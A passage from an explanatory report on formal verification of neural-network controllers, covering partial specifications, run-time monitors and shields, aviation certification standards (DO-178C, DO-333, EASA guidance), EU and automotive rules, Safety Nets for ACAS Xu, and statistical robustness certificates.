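Steve Omohundro, a proponent of provably safe systems, disagreed in the comments on Dickson's essay. He argued that the fundamental laws behind everyday physics are known, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and design rules. He added that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. Another commenter replied that this works for a program's own behaviour but not for its effects on everything else. For example, a series of harmless-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database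 server on the internet. To rule that out, a specification would have to describe every way the outside world can fail.

Nora Ammann answers several of these criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model can be useful without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate if it does, and that prediction may be enough for a safety proof. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a more cautious controller if they differ. Ammann also limits the claim to areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids.

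Evidence from controllers suggests that the reason a proved specification falls short of safety depends on the controller's inputs. For a cruise controller with a few physical inputs, engineers can add sensor errors, harder braking and a longer time limit to the specification. Each addition makes the proof harder, so how well the verification method scales determines how much of the real task they can cover. The proof of the ARCH benchmark takes half a second partly because the benchmark requires so little.

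For a controller that reads camera images, specification limits verification more than computing power does. A verifier a thousand times faster could handle larger images and better distance estimators, but it wouldn't define what counts as a runway image. More computing power helps indirectly by allowing more detailed image models, but engineers would still have to test those models against real cameras.

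### Ruling out particular hazards

Engineers can prove something useful without a complete definition of safety. A partial specification rules out one hazard, such as a machine running two motors in opposite directions at once. The vancomycin proof likewise rules out an excessive concentration but not an ineffective dose. Ammann similarly argues for specifying which states a system may enter in a particular setting, instead of trying to capture everything people value. A partial specification is easier for an expert to check, and a violation points to a specific fault.

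Some partial specifications need no plant model. For example, all else being equal, a cruise controller should never brake less hard when the gap to the car ahead is shorter. This rule covers the whole input space and compares two runs of the same network. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) shows how existing verifiers can check such rules by analyzing two copies of the network together. A controller that does nothing would also pass, so engineers would need to add a rule that requires braking when the gap is short.

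A list of proved properties covers only the hazards that someone thought of. The properties can also conflict. For example, a car that brakes whenever it is uncertain keeps its distance from the car in front but is more likely to be hit from behind. A few systems avoid these problems because a complete reference table already defines the right output, but most have no such table.

Partial specifications can also make the size of the network matter less. Ammann describes the "black-box simplex" architecture, in which an advanced controller operates only while a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 30 metres per second, and its backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The backup needs 90 metres to stop, so a monitor looks two steps ahead and hands over control before the gap falls below that distance. Engineers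 have to verify the monitor and the backup, but not the inside of the network. The safety guarantee still depends on the sensors and the model of the car's dynamics. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 150 metres to stop, and a monitor designed for 90 would hand over too late.

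## What do regulators ask for, and where does formal verification fit?

Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices do not require formal proofs about neural networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest, because its guidance on machine learning names formal methods as an option for some objectives. Most work on certifying networks has also been done in aviation, where authorities already have detailed rules for software.

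### How conventional avionics software earns approval

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which authorities in both the United States and Europe accept as a means of compliance. The effort it requires depends on how serious a failure could be:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition, shown to affect its decision independently |
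| B | Hazardous | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No coverage of the code required |

Developers break each system requirement into detailed software requirements, then link those to the code that implements them and the tests that check them. They also follow the links in reverse, and must justify or remove any code that doesn't trace back to a requirement.

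The coverage rules in the table are a second check. Suppose a program applies the brakes if the gap to the car ahead is below 50 metres and closing. A single test that makes the car brake runs every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also needs a test in which the car doesn't brake. Level A needs three tests: one with a short, closing gap, one with a short gap that isn't closing, and one with a long, closing gap. Developers write the tests from the requirements, so if some code never runs, either a requirement is missing or the code does something nobody asked for.

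### Credit for proofs and tools

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with proofs. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the developers must justify every assumption. Airbus used proofs in place of some unit tests for the A380's software before the supplement appeared in 2011. A general distrust of proof therefore does not explain regulators' caution about neural networks.

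One condition in DO-333 would be difficult for most network proofs to meet. Developers who replace coverage measurements with proofs have to show that their requirements are complete, which means stating the required output for every input condition. The ten ACAS Xu properties that Reluplex checked fall far short of this because they constrain the network only in selected situations.

A companion standard, DO-330, covers tools. Developers must qualify a tool if they rely on its output without checking it. A program that generates flight code could insert a fault, so at level A it needs the strictest of five qualification levels. A verifier can only miss a fault, so it usually needs the lowest level. It needs the second lowest if developers of level A or B software also use its results to skip other work. The lowest level mainly requires evidence that the tool does what its users need, and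 doesn't require an inspection of how its developers wrote it.

Network verifiers may therefore be easier to qualify than their complexity suggests, although some have given wrong answers in competitions, which would count against them. EASA (2026) applies a similar principle to AI-based tools, which may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. By the same reasoning, if a separate program checked a verifier's proof certificates, most of the qualification work could shift from the verifier to that program.

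### Why trained weights break the tracing

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* explains why these methods fail for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote it, work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the US avionics company Collins Aerospace. In conventional software, an engineer can point to the line that implements a requirement, but a single weight in an ACAS Xu network affects the scores for many situations and implements no particular requirement.

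Coverage also loses its value. Every input passes through every layer, so one test can reach 100% coverage. A stricter measure, which requires each ReLU unit to be on in one test and off in another, would hardly help. For the brake controller with two units, the inputs x = −1 and x = 1 satisfy this measure, but neither tests the case where the first unit is on and the second is off, which is the only case where the braking force varies with speed.

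*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) identifies unintended behaviour as the central problem. Tracing and coverage help reviewers find behaviour that no requirement calls for, but developers of neural networks need another way to find it. A proof can rule out particular kinds of unintended behaviour over a whole set of inputs, which is why some aviation engineers are interested in formal verification.

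### What EASA's guidance requires

EASA replaces the missing checks with learning assurance, which covers the data and the training process as well as the finished network. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, running down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean added a second V for machine learning, making a W. Developers first verify the trained model, then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and verify the converted version, called the inference model.

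In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees survive this conversion. Szász and colleagues demonstrated rounding errors and hidden backdoors that show why a proof about the trained model alone is not enough.

EASA set out its expectations in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper lists objectives and, for most of them, an "anticipated" means of compliance. These are the objectives closest to formal verification:

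| Objective | What the applicant should establish | Anticipated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Numerical limits on how much worse the model does on unseen data | Statistical theory, or a large test set |
| LM-10 | The trained model meets its requirements | Tests based on the requirements |
| LM-12 | The trained model is stable over the whole operational design domain | Verification cases, including edge cases |
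| LM-13 | The trained model is robust in adverse conditions | Test cases, with formal methods as a "promising" option |
| IMP-06 | Conversion has not harmed the model's properties | Specific methods, "e.g. formal methods" |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | The inference model is stable and robust | Verification and test cases |

EASA uses "stability" and "robustness" differently from control engineers. In LM-12, "stability" means what verification researchers call local robustness, not settling at a resting point. In LM-13, "robustness" concerns adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera, inputs from outside the operational design domain, and deliberately misleading inputs.

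Statistical theory provides little help with LM-04. The concept paper gives a standard bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data:

gap < √((d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, d measures the flexibility of the model family, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. If d is 100,000, n is a million and δ is 5%, the bound is about 0.55. A network with no errors in training could then be wrong on more than half of new cases. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 12 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that for large models such bounds are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data, and suggests using a large test set in the meantime.

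LM-12 is a better match for formal verification because it covers the whole domain. However, EASA expects it to be met with individual cases, which can cover only a small part of a continuous domain. Another objective, LM-16, calls for an evaluation of performance that covers all pairs of domain parameters. If a controller has five parameters, each divided into ten ranges, there are 1,000 such pairs of ranges, and a few hundred well-chosen tests can cover them. But there are 100,000 combinations of all five, so those tests could easily miss a fault that depends on three parameters at once.

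For LM-13, EASA calls formal methods promising but says that, in the current state of research, they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". This is largely true of networks that read images or long series of measurements. It was already too pessimistic for small controllers, since some proofs about VerticalCAS and ACAS Xu covered wide ranges of altitude, speed and distance. EASA also suggests using optimisation tools to find misleading inputs, which developers can add to the training data. Using a verifier to find failures in this way requires no proof.

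The wording on IMP-06 is stronger, since EASA expects specific verification methods to be necessary and gives formal methods as its example. An applicant could try to prove that the outputs of the trained and converted networks never differ by more than a stated tolerance. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this comparison if the two networks have the same structure.

Restrictions on which networks are eligible may matter more than the choice of evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only networks outside level A and B items, and only those trained offline by supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. Many policies instead learn by reinforcement, trying actions in a simulator and receiving rewards, and a proof of safety would not by itself make them acceptable. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept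 paper that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, which may operate without a human user present (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on August 12.

### The ForMuLA study

EASA has studied formal verification with an industrial partner, Collins Aerospace. They investigated which of EASA's objectives formal methods could support, tried the methods on a real type of product, and published a joint report, *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), in April 2023.

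EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a convolutional neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last, for use in maintenance on the ground. A wrong estimate could lead a mechanic to replace a good bearing or keep a worn one too long. The network never commands the aircraft, so the study did not test closed-loop proofs.

The network reads measurements of the bearing's condition over a period of time. In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) express requirements such as stability and monotonicity as mathematical properties. If x is the set of readings and f(x) is the predicted remaining life, typical properties have these forms:

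- Stability: if x′ differs from x by at most δ, then f(x′) differs from f(x) by at most ε.
- Monotonicity: if x′ shows more wear than x, then f(x′) ≤ f(x).
- If-then: if the readings lie in given ranges, then f(x) lies in a given range.

Ladner and colleagues report that the monotonicity properties in the version Collins contributed to the verification competition cover shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point. Such a property might require, for example, that a 10% increase in vibration readings never lengthens a bearing's predicted life. An engineer can understand and defend this rule without knowing the correct life of any bearing.

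Monotonicity should hold for every possible set of readings, but that input space was too large to analyze efficiently as a whole. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Collins team replaced each global property with many local ones, each centred on a point in the test dataset, and encoded these as linear constraints for an existing verifier. One step of the procedure computed guaranteed bounds, and the other searched for counterexamples by simulation.

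This made the problem manageable but weakened the conclusion. Proofs around individual test points do not cover the space between those points, so the result depends on how well the test data represent real bearings. Kirov and colleagues left it to future work to gather evidence that the replacement is reasonable and to bound the error it introduces.

EASA concluded that the study gave concrete evidence that formal methods, together with statistical techniques, can help verify stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools needed further development to handle larger networks and to be applicable in practice. Network size is now less of a limit for this product, since seven tools settled every instance of the Collins benchmark in 2026. However, faster tools do not remove the gap between local and global properties.

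Collins also had a commercial interest in a positive result. Cofer's slides list "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among the project's goals. This doesn't invalidate the technical findings, but EASA's later, more guarded wording in the concept paper is probably a better guide to how regulators viewed them.

### The European rules in preparation

EASA's concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still in preparation. On November 10, 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a proposed set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second notice would follow in 2026 to add the general framework to the regulations for particular areas of aviation. EASA still described the first notice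 as a proposal in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific regulators.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as technology-independent. If they stay that way, the rules will probably not prescribe formal verification, and applicants will have to find acceptable methods in guidance and industry standards. EASA's concept paper lists only "anticipated" means of compliance, so a company can't know in advance how much other evidence a formal proof will replace.

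A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing the most important of these standards, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee's members hope that authorities will treat it as they treat DO-178C. The draft covers formal methods. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* video series also has an episode on them, with Cofer and Steve Beland of Boeing.

In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first edition of the standard in mid-2026. They reported that it would cover only levels C and D because the committee had not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late to support its rulemaking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objected that the draft concentrated on how developers build a network rather than on evaluating the network they deploy.

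### The FAA's approach

The FAA's objection favours formal verification in one respect, since a proof is evidence about the finished network, however its developers trained it. In meetings with industry, the agency described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence:

- precision, meaning how closely the outputs agree with those expected in the data
- behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
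- expected error
- confidence in the output
- sensitivity to changes in the input
- completeness of the data

A verifier can bound sensitivity directly and prove limits on behaviour within the domain. The expected error and the confidence are statistical quantities, so applicants need representative data to estimate them. No analysis of a network can show that its training data are complete.

The FAA has not written detailed rules for machine learning. Under its 2024 roadmap, applicants use existing procedures wherever possible and agree with the agency on anything new in an "issue paper", which records how a particular project will show compliance. The agency wants to begin with non-critical functions and with "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in service.

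Collins took its Recommended Cruise Level function through this process. The function suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose this function because a bad suggestion would have little effect on safety. It is a level D function, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

Collins submitted a description of the network, its operational design domain and its training data, along with test results on accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements. The FAA approved an issue paper that accepts this kind of evidence for the network and applies to several equipment standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no formal proof among the evidence. They report that the network received no relief from the usual assurance requirements for being one component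 of a larger system.

### The AI Act and robustness standards

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants and AI that acts as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article mentions redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve robustness, but doesn't mention formal proof.

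The word "appropriate" leaves a verifier with nothing definite to check. A company could prove that noise of up to 1% never changes its system's answer, but Article 15 does not specify whether 1% is enough. For each product, someone has to choose the size of the disturbance, the acceptable change in the output and the set of inputs.

Harmonised standards are supposed to provide some of this detail. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to conform with the requirements it covers. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, including on robustness, but they missed the first deadline in 2025.

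The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk requirements, and August 2, 2027 for those covering AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the standards were late.

Article 15 applies to aircraft and cars only indirectly. The Act amends the laws for those industries so that future rules take its high-risk requirements into account. Article 108 does this for aviation, and EASA responded with NPA 2025-07.

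The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) already explains "how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties" of neural networks. Auditors could use it to judge whether a proof follows a recognised method. But the standard is voluntary and does not oblige anyone to produce a proof. Following it also does not by itself give a company the legal presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

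### Cars and insulin controllers

Some rules for automated driving are much more precise. United Nations Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without continuous supervision by the driver. It requires that the system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", which is no easier to formalise than Article 15. For a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead, however, it gives a formula. Provided that the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever

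time to collision > v/12 + 0.35

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second, and the time is in seconds. The formula comes from a simple model in which the car takes 0.35 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the car is 10 metres per second faster, it closes 3.5 metres of the gap while reacting and 8.3 metres while braking, so it needs a gap of about 11.8 metres, or 1.18 seconds at that closing speed.

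A closed-loop verifier could try to prove that a small controller meets this requirement in every permitted cut-in, if the controller receives exact distances and speeds. The regulation doesn't require such a proof. Authorities instead audit the manufacturer's safety documentation and test the car on tracks and roads. They approve the whole vehicle, including its cameras and radar, and a proof about the controller would not show that the car detects the other vehicle in time.

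ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard, lists formal verification as a method for checking software units. It recommends the method for the two most demanding of its four integrity levels and makes no recommendation for or against it at the other two. But like DO-333, it was written for conventional software.

Medical regulators rely more heavily on clinical evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a rule for interoperable automated glycemic controllers, which are software that adjusts insulin doses automatically. The rule requires manufacturers to provide clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic conditions of use, and it does not mention formal proof. A guarantee like the one for vancomycin could strengthen an application, but it would not replace the trial, because it doesn't show that the treatment works.

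The FDA has nevertheless accepted mathematical models of patients for some purposes. In 2008, it allowed researchers to test insulin controllers on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, instead of on animals, before testing them on people. The simulator was developed at the Universities of Virginia and Padova and contained 300 virtual patients. The decision is a useful precedent for closed-loop verification because a regulator accepted a plant model for a limited purpose after examining how well it matched real data.

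### Approvals so far

No regulator appears to have published an approval that relied on a proof about a neural network. The FAA's agreement on the cruise-level function is the closest well-documented case, and the evidence described for it consists of tests.

Several industrial projects have come closer on the technical side. In a collaboration that Cofer describes, Collins researchers used the verifier Marabou on a Boeing collision avoidance network. They proved that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but also found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Coverage measurements cannot reveal unintended faults of this kind.

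Operating conditions don't always fit the boxes that verifiers usually take as input. An aircraft may fly slowly at low altitude and fast at high altitude, but a box that allows both speeds and both altitudes also includes fast flight near the ground. A verifier could then report a violation in conditions that never occur. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu proposes approximating the operational design domain with a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains a set of points. Leading verifiers can handle such shapes directly. But if engineers build the hull from recorded flights, they still have to show that it includes legitimate conditions missing from the recordings.

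The most complete demonstration concerns a network that approximates a known function. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes how Collins divided the whole input space of an avionics function into regions and tried to prove that the network's error stayed below a limit in each. When a proof failed, the engineers added data and divided the region further. For example, if the correct output in a region lies between 9 and 11, and the verifier shows that the network's output lies between 9.5 and 10.8, the error there can't exceed 1.8.

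This method addresses EASA's objective LM-04 with a guarantee instead of a statistical bound. It also comes close to the complete requirements DO-333 calls for, because the original function defines the right output for every input. It works only for functions with a few bounded inputs, and engineers could also test many of these functions very densely. Cofer lists dense testing alongside formal methods as a way to justify the absence of unintended behaviour. Rounding the inputs to a fixed grid can make exhaustive testing possible, if the grid is coarse enough and the function remains accurate.

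The way authorities are introducing machine learning also limits the value of a proof. At level D, applicants can often satisfy the regulator with tests, so a proof saves them little. EASA does not yet accept networks at levels A and B, where tests alone are least convincing. In the near future, a proof is therefore most likely to earn credit at level C.

Cofer proposes a second route, in which authorities could admit networks at any level, including A, if the networks have only a few well-defined numerical inputs and developers can show that there is no unintended behaviour. The argument for this is that strong evidence is possible for simple networks, so there is less reason to restrict them to harmless tasks. The argument for caution is that regulators have little experience with these methods, and a mistake in a specification or a verifier does much less harm in an advisory function.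 EASA's initial limits exclude the most studied example, collision avoidance for airliners, because developers normally build that software to level B, so it cannot show which view is right.

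## How could verification evidence be made usable in compliance and audit?

A regulator can give credit for a proof only if an auditor can check it and see which part of the safety argument it supports. Researchers have proposed several ways to make this possible. Safety Nets and run-time shields change the controller so engineers have less to prove about the network. The other proposals change the evidence a developer submits.

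### Safety Nets

A Safety Net suits a network that replaces a known table, as the ACAS Xu networks do. Engineers train the network on the table, compare its answers with the table's, and store the cases it gets wrong in a second table of exceptions. In flight, the system searches the exceptions first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there. The system therefore agrees with the original table wherever the engineers checked it, although a less accurate network requires a larger table of exceptions.

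The design addresses a shortage of memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ACAS Xu table needs at least 4 gigabytes, whereas a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes. The design also gives auditors a clear standard to check against, and regulators already trust tables of this kind. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the FAA has accepted ACAS Xa, the table-based version for airliners, and that European approval followed in March 2025.

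Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, built an early Safety Net for horizontal advice, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built two in 2026. One was for VerticalCAS and the other for HorizontalCAS, a similar simplified system that advises turns:

| | 2021 study | HorizontalCAS, 2026 | VerticalCAS, 2026 |
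|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers checked | 304,000 boxes | 2.2 million grid points | 36.5 million grid points |
| Network agrees with table | 95.4% to 95.8% | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 122 to 218 MB | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of exception table | 39 to 162 kB | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |

A MiB is about 5% larger than a megabyte. The network sizes for 2021 come from Christensen and colleagues' summary of that study and may be wrong. Slides by Pagetti (2023), a co-author of the 2021 paper, give 3 MB for a set of 45 networks. That smaller figure is more plausible, because 45 networks with 13,000 parameters each, at four bytes per parameter, take up about 2.3 MB.

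An auditor of the 2026 systems would receive the original tables, the networks, the exceptions and a program that compares them. The researchers have published their networks, exceptions and code. One VerticalCAS decision takes about 46 microseconds on an ordinary processor, so the auditor could repeat the whole comparison in about half an hour, without a verifier or a proof. However, the comparison should run on the flight computer, because adding numbers in a different order could change the advisory when two scores are nearly equal.

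Christensen and colleagues' comparison with the 4-gigabyte table overstates the memory savings, because HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS cover much less than the real system. HorizontalCAS, for example, fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. A plain list with one byte for the advisory at each grid point would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than the Safety Nets, which total 4.8 and 223 MiB. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VerticalCAS system to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the list. Compression would matter more for a full ACAS Xu, which they estimate at 1.2 billion states for each part of the table that one network replaces.

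### Boxes and grid points

The two studies checked different things. Damour and colleagues divided the space of possible encounters into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries. For each box, they used a verifier to find every advisory the network could give inside it. The box passed if each of these advisories matched the table's advisory at one or more corners. In 87% of the boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, so the network had to give that advisory throughout the box to pass. Boxes that failed went into the exception table.

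Christensen and colleagues ran their networks only at the grid points. A real encounter almost never falls exactly on one, so their system moves each measurement to the nearest point before choosing an advisory. The original tables instead store a score for every advisory and interpolate between neighbouring points.

These rules agree at every grid point but can give different advice between them. The HorizontalCAS grid has adjacent points at distances of 2,000 and 3,000 feet. Suppose that at 2,000 feet the table scores "strong left" 10 and "weak left" 4, that at 3,000 feet it scores them 3 and 5, and that the highest score wins. For an intruder at 2,600 feet, interpolation gives "strong left" 5.8 and "weak left" 4.6, so the original system commands a strong turn. The Safety Net rounds the distance to 3,000 feet and commands a weak turn.

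The grid check is complete in one sense, because rounding leaves finitely many cases and the auditor can know the answer in each. But it doesn't show that the rounding is safe. Engineers would need a closed-loop proof or a large set of simulations of the rounded system to show that. Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every grid point meets several of EASA's objectives, including the one on performance with unseen data, because no grid points remain unseen. An auditor could reasonably reply that the operational design domain is continuous.

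Checking boxes avoids this problem but takes much longer. After a fast first pass of about 15 minutes, Damour and colleagues' exact solvers ran for 48 to 63 hours on the 304,000 boxes. If the speeds and the time to loss of vertical separation also varied, there would be about 37 billion boxes, which would take more than 600 years to check at the same average rate. Today's verifiers are far faster, but the number of boxes would still be a serious obstacle.

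Neither study shows that the table itself is safe. A Safety Net copies any bad advice in the original table, and it doesn't help with tasks that have no reference table, such as driving from camera images.

### Shields and monitors

A shield is a simple component that enforces a contract at run time, by replacing any command that breaks the rule before it reaches the plant. Suppose that the wind can push the taxiing aircraft up to 0.5 metres between decisions. The shield accepts a command u if

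|x + 0.5u| ≤ 4.5

and otherwise steers towards the centre line at one metre per second. An accepted command leaves the aircraft within 4.5 metres before the wind acts and within 5 metres after it. The replacement command is also safe, because it moves an aircraft at 5 metres back to 4.5. An aircraft that starts within 5 metres therefore stays there whatever the network does, and the developers can retrain the network without a new safety proof.

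A monitor, by contrast, hands control to a backup when the safety argument's assumptions no longer hold. Both ideas are well established. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, by Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, applies one such design to autonomous systems that rely on deep learning. A handbook from the European space standards body (ECSS, 2024) includes guidance on a "safety cage" around AI functions.

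An auditor would receive the code of the shield, a proof about its rule and the plant model, and test results for the switch between controllers. All of these fit existing software standards much better than a network does. Several things remain to be shown:

- **The sensors must be accurate enough.** If the aircraft is 5 metres to the right but the sensor reads 4, the shield accepts a full-speed command to the right, because 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. The aircraft is then 5.5 metres out even without wind. Engineers can subtract the largest sensor error from the limit, but they have to know what it is.
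- **The command must arrive in time.** Nesti and colleagues point out that graphics processors shorten a network's average response time but make it much less predictable. The shield needs a deadline after which it acts without the network.
- **A safe backup must exist.** A car can usually brake to a stop. An aircraft on a collision course has no equivalent, so its backup would have to be another collision avoidance system.
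- **The system must still do its job.** A network that the shield constantly overrules is safe but useless.

Proofs about the network are still useful for the last of these. If a verifier shows that the network's own commands satisfy the rule for every x between −5 and 5, the shield never has to act under the modelled conditions. The taxiing network satisfies the rule throughout this range. A proof about this particular network can also tolerate much larger sensor errors than a shield can, because the shield has to allow for any command. The network steers left at full speed whenever the sensor places the aircraft at least one metre to the right, so it keeps the aircraft within 5 metres even if the sensor is wrong by 4 metres.

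In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) object that if retraining makes a policy forget how to behave safely, a shield can hide this from developers by correcting the policy's commands. An auditor could therefore require a log of every intervention, so that a rising rate after an update leads to an investigation.

### A proof inside an assurance case

In an assurance case, a proof about the taxiing network would support only part of the claim a regulator cares about. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) develops argument patterns for assurance cases and applies them to ACAS Xu, based on an unfinished draft of the aviation industry's standard for machine learning. Damour and colleagues' assurance case for their hybrid system has 120 elements.

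A much shorter case is enough to show the structure. The top-level claim is that the aircraft stays within 5 metres of the centre line while taxiing. Five smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The modelled aircraft stays within 5 metres if the wind pushes it at most 0.5 metres between decisions | Proof with a barrier function |
| The flight computer gives the same commands as the verified network | Analysis of the code and tests on that computer |
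| The real aircraft moves as the model predicts | Taxi trials on dry and wet surfaces |
| The wind never pushes the aircraft more than 0.5 metres between decisions | Records from earlier taxi runs |
| The system stops the aircraft if a sensor fails | Tests with deliberately faulty signals |

The first claim has no exceptions, but the claim about the wind does, because it rests on records. Suppose the developers have records of 10,000 taxi runs, and the wind limit held in all of them. If those runs are typical, the developers can say with 95% confidence that the limit fails in fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000. An airport with 100,000 taxi runs a year could then have up to about 30 that the proof does not cover. The top-level claim can therefore no longer include the word "never", although most of these runs would probably still end safely, since a strong gust matters only when the aircraft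 is already near its own limit.

Writing the argument out this way helps the developers decide what to improve. A controller that could correct by 0.6 metres per decision would help, because the same proof would then allow for stronger wind. A monitor that stops the aircraft when a weather station reports gusts near the limit would also help, but a better verifier would add nothing to this case.

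Developers can also move some assumptions into the proof. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025) extends safety proofs that hold for unlimited time to cover small errors in sensing, actuation and computation. It treats control as a game in which one player chooses the commands and the other chooses the errors. An auditor still needs evidence that real errors stay within the stated limits, but no longer has to judge informally whether the proof still holds with them.

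Some notations for assurance cases include "defeaters", which are stated reasons why a conclusion might be false. Damour and colleagues use one to question their own central argument, noting that matching the standard table might not be enough because nobody can trace how the network reaches its answers. They respond with simulations that compare the hybrid system with the original. Defeaters matter because an assurance case without them gives only the argument of people who want approval. A reviewer can check a barrier function mechanically, but no comparable check reveals that the case has left out a claim, such as one about another vehicle crossing the taxiway.

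### Statistical certificates

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose replacing formal proof with a statistical test. A regulator sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate. The developer then samples the system's behaviour and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate. The system passes if this limit is no higher than δ. An auditor would receive δ, the disturbance range, the sampling procedure and the result, and could repeat the test without seeing the network's weights.

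The method has two parts. The tool RoMA takes one input, such as an image of a pedestrian, and adds many random disturbances. For each version, it records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to these values and uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the estimates over a random sample of inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages:

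true failure rate ≤ estimated rate + √(ln(1/a) / (2n))

Here n is the number of sampled inputs and a is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. If n is 10,000 and a is 1%, the margin is 1.5%, so the limit could not be below 1.5% even if the estimated rate were zero.

Levy and Perl's example is an automatic emergency brake with a target of one failure in a billion hours, the figure used for catastrophic failures in aviation. They present no measured results for it. Their pass rule treats the target as a failure rate per input, in which case the formula requires about 2.3 billion billion inputs. This would take about 73,000 years at a million inputs per second. Converting hours to inputs makes the target even harder to meet, because a camera that takes 20 images a second produces 72,000 an hour.

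Much of the difficulty comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl acknowledge is conservative and might lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. If engineers simply count failures and see none, they need only about 4.6 billion independent inputs for the same target and confidence, which takes 77 minutes at the same speed.

The bell curve is a more serious weakness because it can make a system look too safe. Suppose the confidence in the wrong answer averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network fails above 0.5. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so the curve gives a failure rate of about one in a billion. But a sample of 1,000 disturbances can't show what happens that far out. If one disturbance in 10,000 caused a failure, the sample would miss it 90% of the time, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of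 about 100,000. Levy and Perl test whether the sample fits a bell curve and accept that the guarantee no longer holds if it doesn't, but such a test can check only the part of the curve where there are data.

In earlier tests on ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1%. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method needed hours. These results are good evidence that RoMA can measure common failures, but agreement to within 1% is little evidence of its accuracy for an event expected once in a billion cases.

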